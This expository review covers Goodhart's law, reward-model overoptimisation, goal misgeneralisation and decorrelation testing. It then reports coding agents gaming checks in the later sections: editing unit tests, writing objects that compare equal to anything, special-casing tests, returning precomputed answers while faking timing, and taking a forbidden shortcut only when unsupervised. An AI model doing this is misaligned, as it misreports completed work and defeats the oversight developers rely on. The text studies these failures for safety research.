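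Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a penalty on KL divergence from the original model can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave like the original except that, very rarely, it produces an output with an enormous erroneous reward t. If it does so with probability c/t, its average reward rises by about c. As t grows, the behaviour gets rarer and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The model can therefore reach any average reward while barely drifting from the original and becoming no more useful. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound.

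Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests, and one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 to its KL divergence and gained less than 0.03 in reward, whereas the theorem describes a large gain in reward for a small increase in KL divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors.

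If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, true quality should keep rising under optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. In their example, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The grader is exact except on mediocre work, with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The grader is unbiased at every level of quality, and both quality and error are light-tailed. But extremely high scores come overwhelmingly from mediocre work with a large positive error, because work good enough to score that high without an error is even rarer. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the work above it tends to zero.

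El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when a proxy's errors have heavier tails on worse outcomes, optimising the proxy can make the goal fall without limit, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. A designer therefore needs to know where a proxy's errors occur as well as how large they are.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

A proxy's errors often cluster in bad outcomes because training finds behaviour that nobody had sampled. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) allows for this by defining a proxy as a reward that has to correlate with the true reward only under a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy.

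One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained only on speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Its true reward was about −57,400, compared with about −2,300 for the base policy. In their other four environments, which included a simulator of insulin treatment and the training of a language model, the proxy also correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it also left the true reward below the base policy's.

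Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The gains are relative to the base policy, r is the correlation under that policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², becomes very large when the new policy often does things that the base policy almost never did. The designer subtracts 0.14√χ² from the proxy gain at r = 0.99, and 0.87√χ² at r = 0.5. If the result is above zero, the true reward has improved.

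The bound holds only if the base policy sometimes does everything the new policy does. The locked-door correlation of 0.47 comes from a building where an agent never locks anyone's door, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about an agent that starts locking them, however many ordinary nights are sampled.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments produced the best-known formulas for the rise and fall of true quality. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

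They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends down more gradually, because log d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

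For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d, its square root, is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The researchers chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up longer under optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence when the optimised model grew from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since regressional error alone would slow the gold score's rise without reversing it.

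*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, and finds that overoptimisation occurs there too. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

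Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so a developer who lets K grow much faster than log M gains nothing more and risks overoptimisation. More data also brings sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

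Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root-of-log curve accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. It fitted clearly better than curves proportional to M or √M, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well. Like the 2022 study, theirs used a model in place of people, so neither can detect a gap between the answers people prefer and what they need.

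### Whether every proxy fails under enough pressure

When errors are normal and independent, the winning score overstates quality more as the designer selects more strongly. Strathern's universal wording of Goodhart's law is therefore true in the sense that the measure gets worse. But quality also keeps rising, so the measure remains a good target.

Some proxies remain safe however hard an agent optimises them. One proof by Aouad and colleagues uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given all the comparisons collected. Whatever an agent selects with this proxy, its average true reward equals its average proxy reward, so maximising the proxy on average also maximises the true reward on average. Optimising beyond what the data can support brings no further gain but does no harm. The proof assumes that the available answers are independent of the rewards and the data, and that the agent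 can't alter the scoring. A trained reward model only approximates this expected reward, and the approximation is likely to be worst on the unusual answers that optimisation tends to select.

The theorems that predict harm also hold only under certain conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result requires errors that have heavy enough tails or that depend on the goal. Neth's result requires a neglected feature that competes for resources and whose loss would outweigh any gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the broader claim that, under conditions it calls natural, virtually any objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, so the damage still depends on how much optimisation pressure the agent can apply.

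The universal claim therefore does not always hold, but it is a sensible default assumption about a capable agent with many possible actions. A designer who wants to treat a proxy as an exception should be able to show that its errors are small, that they don't cluster in bad outcomes, and that the agent can't create cases unlike those in the sample.

### Whether more tools make hacking worse

Each tool gives an agent new actions, and some of them may raise the score without helping with the task. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that hacking must therefore get worse as agents gain tools. They start from five axioms, the first four of which they present as undeniable to any alignment researcher:

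- The quality of an agent's work has several dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- Its resources are finite.
- Tools interact, so each new tool adds dimensions of quality for its combinations with existing tools as well as for its own use.

The first four axioms lead to a version of the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 result that an agent with limited effort puts too little of it into work that nobody measures. Wang and Huang allow the agent to care partly about the true goal, but the agent still shifts effort away from the unmeasured dimensions as long as the evaluation has some influence.

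The fifth axiom carries the argument about tools. With T tools, Wang and Huang assume at least

N = T + a × T(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, where a is the share of pairs of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that can afford five checks per tool would see its coverage fall from 91% to 10%. In general, coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

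The size of the effect depends heavily on a. If one pair of tools in ten interacts, the same team could cover every dimension at 10 tools and still cover 84% of them at 100. Wang and Huang also keep a fixed as tools are added. If each new tool interacted with only a handful of others, however many were available, the number of dimensions would grow in proportion to T and coverage need not collapse. Wang and Huang rule out tools that never interact, but they don't consider this intermediate case.

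Coverage is also an imperfect guide to harm, because it counts trivial and dangerous interactions equally. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls, but not that losses grow "without bound", as they write of hacking severity in their abstract. They cite their first proposition for the step from lower coverage to greater distortion, but it proves only that some distortion exists, not that it increases as coverage falls.

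Wang and Huang also respond weakly to the suggestion that a single score could judge the whole outcome. They argue that a single number controls only one direction out of N and so loses the most information, but their own model defines the true goal as a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions. An evaluator that reported this sum accurately would leave the agent no reason to neglect any dimension. The supervisor who knows every resident does this for the patrol with one score per round. A single score works if it responds to each dimension with the right weight, but evaluators that can provide one are expensive or unavailable when the category is hidden.

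Wang and Huang argue plausibly that teams will struggle to test every combination of tools, but their axioms do not prove that hacking must worsen with each added tool. They report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model tool sets of different sizes and measuring its work on qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

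## Testing which rule an agent has learned

An agent can learn the wrong rule even if the designer scores every action correctly. In the patrol's training building, every stranger locks the door and no resident does, so checking strangers' rooms and checking locked rooms earn the same rewards. If the agent can also ask through the door who is inside, it can follow either rule.

| | Stranger | Resident |
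|---|---|---|
| Locked | Checked under both rules | **Checked only under the lock rule** |
| Unlocked | **Checked only under the stranger rule** | Checked under neither rule |

The rules lead to different behavior only in the two cells in bold, and the training building has no rooms in either. The 1,000-room building from the locked-door table has 190 rooms in these cells, belonging to 180 residents who lock their doors and 10 strangers who don't. A decorrelation test uses cases from these two cells.

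### Why training may settle on the signal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxies depend on simpler features or because they bring reward more often. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that simplicity matters because a simpler rule constrains fewer of a network's parameters, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiment. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

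A small model by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, shows how an early lead can decide the outcome. The agent follows rule i with probability wᵢ, and that rule earns an average reward rᵢ in training. The probabilities come from adjustable scores, one per rule, and training raises each score at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

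where r̄ is the agent's current average reward. The probability of any rule that earns less than the best shrinks towards zero. When two rules tie for the best reward, the one the agent already follows more often gains faster, and its lead widens as long as worse rules remain in the mix. If the lock rule starts slightly ahead of the stranger rule, perfectly correct rewards will put it further ahead. The model holds the rules themselves fixed, which real training does not.

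A few training environments that separate the proxy from the true goal may not be enough to rule out an agent that follows the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training environment *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall well short of the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most one point in each distinguishing environment. If those environments make up a share of ε or less, its average loss is at most ε, so training can stop with that agent. The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent.

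### Coins, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues carried out the first experiments designed to show this failure in trained agents. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

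The agent did collect some coins on the way, so a raw score can misleadingly suggest partial success. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, and the agent's reward hardly changed.

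Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger percentages improved reliability further.

The 2% figure is for CoinRun, and the share needed varies between games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With standard training, agents in two of the games followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, they stopped at about 1%. Agents that followed the proxy still scored well on ordinary levels and collected plenty of proxy reward on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills.

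Small variations in where the goal appeared during training had mixed effects. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a CoinRun level learned to fetch them from anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, the agent still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

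The proxy doesn't have to coincide with the goal at all. In keys and chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

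Shah and colleagues showed that an agent's own actions can create the new situation. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, while a shield destroyed any monster that hit it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth having. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

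The sphere-following agent trained with a partner that always visited the spheres in the correct order. The partner sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the route. Its reward did not depend on following the partner, though training included a side task of predicting the partner's position. When the partner instead visited the spheres in the worst order, the agent followed it, received negative reward and scored far below a policy of random actions.

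Shah and colleagues found this last failure in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. They designed many of their other examples to fail, and they point out that such examples reveal little about how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice.

### Language models and the letter A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (August 2026) ran a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, and trained other copies on the same questions with the options shuffled. Every reward was correct. They then tested both sets on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

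After the biased training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of answers right, about the same as guessing. Its counterpart trained on shuffled options got 67% right. The accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate under the same biased training, so neither the reward nor model size alone predicts which rule a model will learn. The first stage of training rewarded a letter with no reasoning, which may have made the shortcut easier to find.

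Some of the models could still do the mathematics. In one example, a model correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but answered A when $2 was option D. For the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, a check that matched the final number in the reasoning found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 19% of responses, while a language model acting as judge found it in 66%. The true frequency is uncertain, but both figures are far above those for the model trained on shuffled options (0% and 6%). A tester who graded only the reasoning would have missed many wrong answers.

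The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the smaller Qwen model chose A between 72% and 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after shuffled training. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and in none when the researchers swapped the two options. Without the swap, a tester might have concluded that the model preferred violence.

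Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions. Some recovered well, but the smaller Qwen model still chose the killing option in 70% of samples when that option came first. In two of its three training runs, it also still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a more artificial case, in which a model's answers depended on a label. They first taught a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model then answered as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. When the same questions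 were labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

In another version, the labels were years. Models trained on tasks labeled 2025 still performed poorly on tasks labeled 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve their performance on 2027 tasks. The researchers planted these rules deliberately and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. But their models show that good performance under one label does not necessarily carry over to another, even when the questions are identical.

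### Running a decorrelation test

The tester first lists every feature that accompanied the category in training, including ones nobody intended as clues, such as the position of an answer, the length of an episode or a label at the top of a prompt. For the patrol, suppose the list contains the lock and a suitcase outside the door, and that in training strangers had both and residents had neither. The tester starts with these two cases and changes one signal at a time.

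| Occupant | Door | Suitcase | Checked if the agent follows strangers | Checked if it follows locks | Checked if it follows suitcases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Locked | None | No | Yes | No |
| Resident | Unlocked | Outside | No | No | Yes |
| Stranger | Unlocked | Outside | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stranger | Locked | None | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rule produces a different column of answers. If the tester instead changed the lock and the suitcase together, the lock rule and the suitcase rule would give the same answers. A toy example from Shah and colleagues shows what can go wrong when choices don't separate the features. An assistant learns a traveller's tastes from two past bookings. Both times, the traveller chose the only non-stop flight. These choices fit both a traveller who likes cheap daytime flights and one who likes expensive night flights, and the assistant happens to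 learn the preference for expensive night flights.

The test needs controls. The tester should also run the two ordinary cases, because an agent that fails those has a more basic problem. The agent must be able to find out who is inside, or its errors will reflect missing information. As CoinRun showed, the tester also needs to know how well an agent that ignored the category would score.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training method includes an automated search that could suggest cases nobody had thought of. It looks for environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. That score is hard to estimate. In keys and chests, one version of the search estimated it from the best result achieved so far and failed to pick out the distinguishing levels.

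A handful of cases will usually show which of two rules an agent follows. A patrol that goes by locks will check nearly all of ten locked residents' rooms, and one that goes by strangers will check almost none. Showing that failures are rare takes many more cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, after a clean result:

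p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no failures in 300 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. With no failures in 50 trials, the limit is 5.8%. Mishra and colleagues give 7% for their 0 failures in 50 trials because they use a two-sided interval and a different approximation. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the tester then needs 473 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it below 1%.

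Each row of the table needs its own 300 trials, because disturbing residents and missing strangers are separate failures and each may have more than one cause. In the 1,000-room building, 300 random rooms would include only about three strangers behind unlocked doors. If the agent handled all three correctly, the tester could conclude only that it misses such strangers less than 63% of the time. Finding 300 of these strangers by random sampling would take about 30,000 rooms, so the tester has to stage the cases, for example by asking volunteers who aren't on the tenant register to leave their doors unlocked.

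The trials must also be sampled independently from the situations that matter. Checking the same room 300 times mostly tests that room. Mishra and colleagues' 50 samples all came from one prompt, so their 7% applies only to that prompt. Separate training runs can also differ, so a clean result for one trained agent is weak evidence about the next. And 300 trials with cooperative volunteers don't set any limit on failures when somebody is trying to fool the patrol.

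### Rival rules and mixed goals

Any finite set of results fits more than one rule. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to move towards the wall where the coin used to be. To distinguish between these rules, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, which favours "move right". Other rules also fit this result, such as "move right unless something blocks the way".

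In practice, a tester doesn't need to identify the agent's exact rule, because two rules that differ only in situations the agent will never meet serve the designer equally well. The tester needs to rule out the alternatives that would cause harm in use, starting with the most likely. This argument is weaker for an agent that can recognise a test, as some language models can when a grader is visible, because the agent may follow a different rule once the test is over.

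An agent may also have no single goal. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not the coin was there, yet the actor kept moving through the wall. The shield-collecting agent did not fully follow either of two rules, since it took more shields than it needed but still collected some apples. Before its final training, Barzdukas and colleagues' model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest of the time.

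Some systems may not have goals in any useful sense. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* discusses a robot programmed to find anything that looks blue and shoot it with a laser. The post quotes a passage that calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", but argues that if the robot had instead learned from rewards for hitting blue objects, it would look like a badly designed maximiser.

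Langosco and colleagues try to settle such cases with probabilities. For a recorded path τ, they compare

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over fixed rules d for turning observations into actions. Each η is the probability assigned to that goal or rule before seeing the path. If the agent earns little reward in the test but the goals predict its paths better than the fixed rules do, the researchers count the failure as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked efficiently to the wrong square, and 7% to one that wandered at random when moved from its usual start. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments and that it is hard to choose sensible probabilities for the goals.

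A decorrelation test avoids this problem because it measures how often the agent acts on each signal in each kind of case. If a patrol checks 40% of residents' locked rooms, the designer can measure that fault and try to reduce it, whether the patrol has one goal, several or none.

### When the category itself breaks down

To run a decorrelation test, somebody must be able to say which category each case belongs to. Armstrong and colleagues use the term *model splintering* for when conditions change so much that previously valid definitions and concepts no longer hold. Suppose the patrol's building starts to accept short lets booked online. A guest who has paid for the week is not on the tenant register and has not signed in at the desk. This guest is a stranger by the designer's definition, but is entitled to be there. In the training building, "unknown to the desk" and "not entitled to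 be here" had applied to the same people.

A resident who locks the door may be new to the agent, but a guard can still identify them as a resident, and more cases of that kind would help. More cases won't settle how to classify the short-let guest, so the designer has to decide which of the two meanings the patrol should serve.

Langosco and colleagues created a similar ambiguity in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training had not distinguished between the two.

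One reply is that the agent should notice the ambiguity and act cautiously. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020), Armstrong imagines an agent that has learned to reach a red door and now finds only a blue door and a red window. Its training fits a reward for doors and a reward for red objects equally well. Armstrong suggests that it visit both, in an order that depends on the layout and on which reward is more likely. If it can ask for clarification, it should, even if asking has some drawback.

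Armstrong and colleagues tested a version of this idea on CoinRun with a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. The method compared unlabelled images from the new levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate goals, which amounted to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and an agent that pursued the average of the two goals got it in 65.42%. When a person chose between the goals by looking at one typical image of each, the figure rose to 71.70%. The person could make that choice because one of the candidates was the intended goal and "get the coin" still meant the same thing in the new levels. In the example of the short-let guest, the designer would first have to work out what the answer should be.

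## Language-model agents that satisfy the check and not the task

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the hidden category is "task done as intended" and the signal is "check passed". The check is often a set of unit tests, which run parts of the program and compare the results with expected values. The tests cover only part of what the developer wanted, and an agent with access to the test files may be able to change them.

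Researchers call it cheating when an agent passes the check, or tries to, in a way the developer would reject, even if the agent does not recognise this.

### How training can reward passing the check

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

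Suppose a task has a faulty test that no correct program can pass. In a group of eight attempts, seven honest ones fail and score 0, while one edits the test and scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +2.65 for the attempt that edited the test and −0.38 for each honest failure, so training makes the model more likely to edit tests. On a sound task that the model solves every time, all eight attempts score 1, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. As the model masters the sound tasks, the faulty ones can therefore supply a growing share of what it learns.

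Training can reinforce a cheat only after the model has tried it. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at the faulty task, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one cheat, so the cheat will probably occur in a large training run.

A grader that reads the work can also reward the wrong thing. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language-model judge scored answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). During training, one model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could give those answers high scores. The paper measured the effect by regrading the suspect answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

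Some rewarded habits are harmless but odd. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained against that reward model learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI used some of these models' answers to tune new models, several of which then mentioned creatures excessively.

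### A gap that opens during training

Outsiders can rarely watch a commercial model learn to cheat, because its developer keeps the training private. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied the process in small open models. It converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of simple grid games, into text. Some of the games have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

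In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The hidden reward penalises every crossing, but the observed reward penalises crossing only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a small track, but it earns observed reward for stepping onto arrow tiles, so it can keep earning reward by stepping on and off the same one.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no gap of this kind. The table gives approximate scores for the larger models after training.

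| Game | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion parameters, two of three runs | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion parameters | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion parameters | 22 | 0 |

In Absent Supervisor, training improved both rewards, but the hidden one less than the observed one. The researchers had to stop the 14-billion-parameter runs in both games before learning levelled off.

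Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration. They think the models never tried the safe strategy because they were competent enough to find a rewarding one at once. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome. Giving the models a longer history of their own moves, or crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, didn't help.

The paper's own figures suggest a simpler cause. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps of Boat Race without any training on the game. It earned a hidden reward of 48, close to the maximum, but an observed reward of only 24. The trained models earned an observed reward of 22 by stepping back and forth, so they would have gained little by switching to laps even if they had tried them. In Absent Supervisor, more exploration might teach an agent to avoid the shortcut while the supervisor is there, but nothing in the observed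 reward would discourage the shortcut once the supervisor has gone.

Training worked well at every model size in Distributional Shift, a game whose reward matches the designer's goal and whose layout changes between training and testing. But in Island Navigation, where the reward also matches the goal, most of the models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and so stopped the penalty for each extra step.

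### Tests that contradict the instructions

A benchmark score alone doesn't show whether an agent did the work. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking a website that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from tasks that no agent could pass honestly. They adapted two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs in real software. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected value, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, it added a test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers prompted agents to follow the instructions and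 leave the tests alone, so any pass counted as cheating.

This is a decorrelation test in which passing the check and doing the task require different behavior in every case. To confirm that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the researchers ran the original correct solutions and a solution that changed nothing. They discarded any task that either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

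GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others obeyed but wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, counted calls to a function so that it could return different answers to the same input, or wrote special cases for the tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats on the conflicting tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating across all four methods.

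The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them under a loose prompt but on only 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any inconsistent test. o3 still cheated on 33% under that strict prompt. The loosest prompt asked agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of what counted as cheating was a possible interpretation of contradictory instructions. But GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on SWE-bench came from a version of the strict prompt, and a looser one raised it only to 66%.

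Agents also cheated more when they were allowed several submissions with feedback. Averaged over the models, the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%. When the researchers let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So some models cheated partly because the set-up gave them no acceptable way to report failure.

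### A visible grader as a cue

An agent that can read its scoring program can see exactly what earns a high score. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, compares how often OpenAI's o3 cheated on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where o3 could see the entire scoring function, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30% or higher. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

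In one of these runs, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so the code appeared to run almost instantly.

METR suggests that seeing the scoring function made it easier for the model to bypass and drew the model's attention to that kind of solution. But the two sets of tasks also differed in difficulty, in the software that connected the model to its tools, and in how METR searched for cheating. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. On RE-Bench, staff inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. Reading every run uncovered many failed attempts to cheat that inspecting high scores had missed, so some of the difference between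 the two sets may come from the closer search.

Zhong and colleagues varied agents' access to the tests while keeping the tasks the same. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only preserved legitimate performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still cheat in other ways. The hidden-test result doesn't isolate the effect of the cue, because hiding a test removes both the reminder of it and the information an agent needs to write a special case.

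In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that a grader can influence a model's behaviour well beyond ordinary coding tasks. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They think ordinary training could plausibly produce a similar result without their usual efforts to prevent and detect it.

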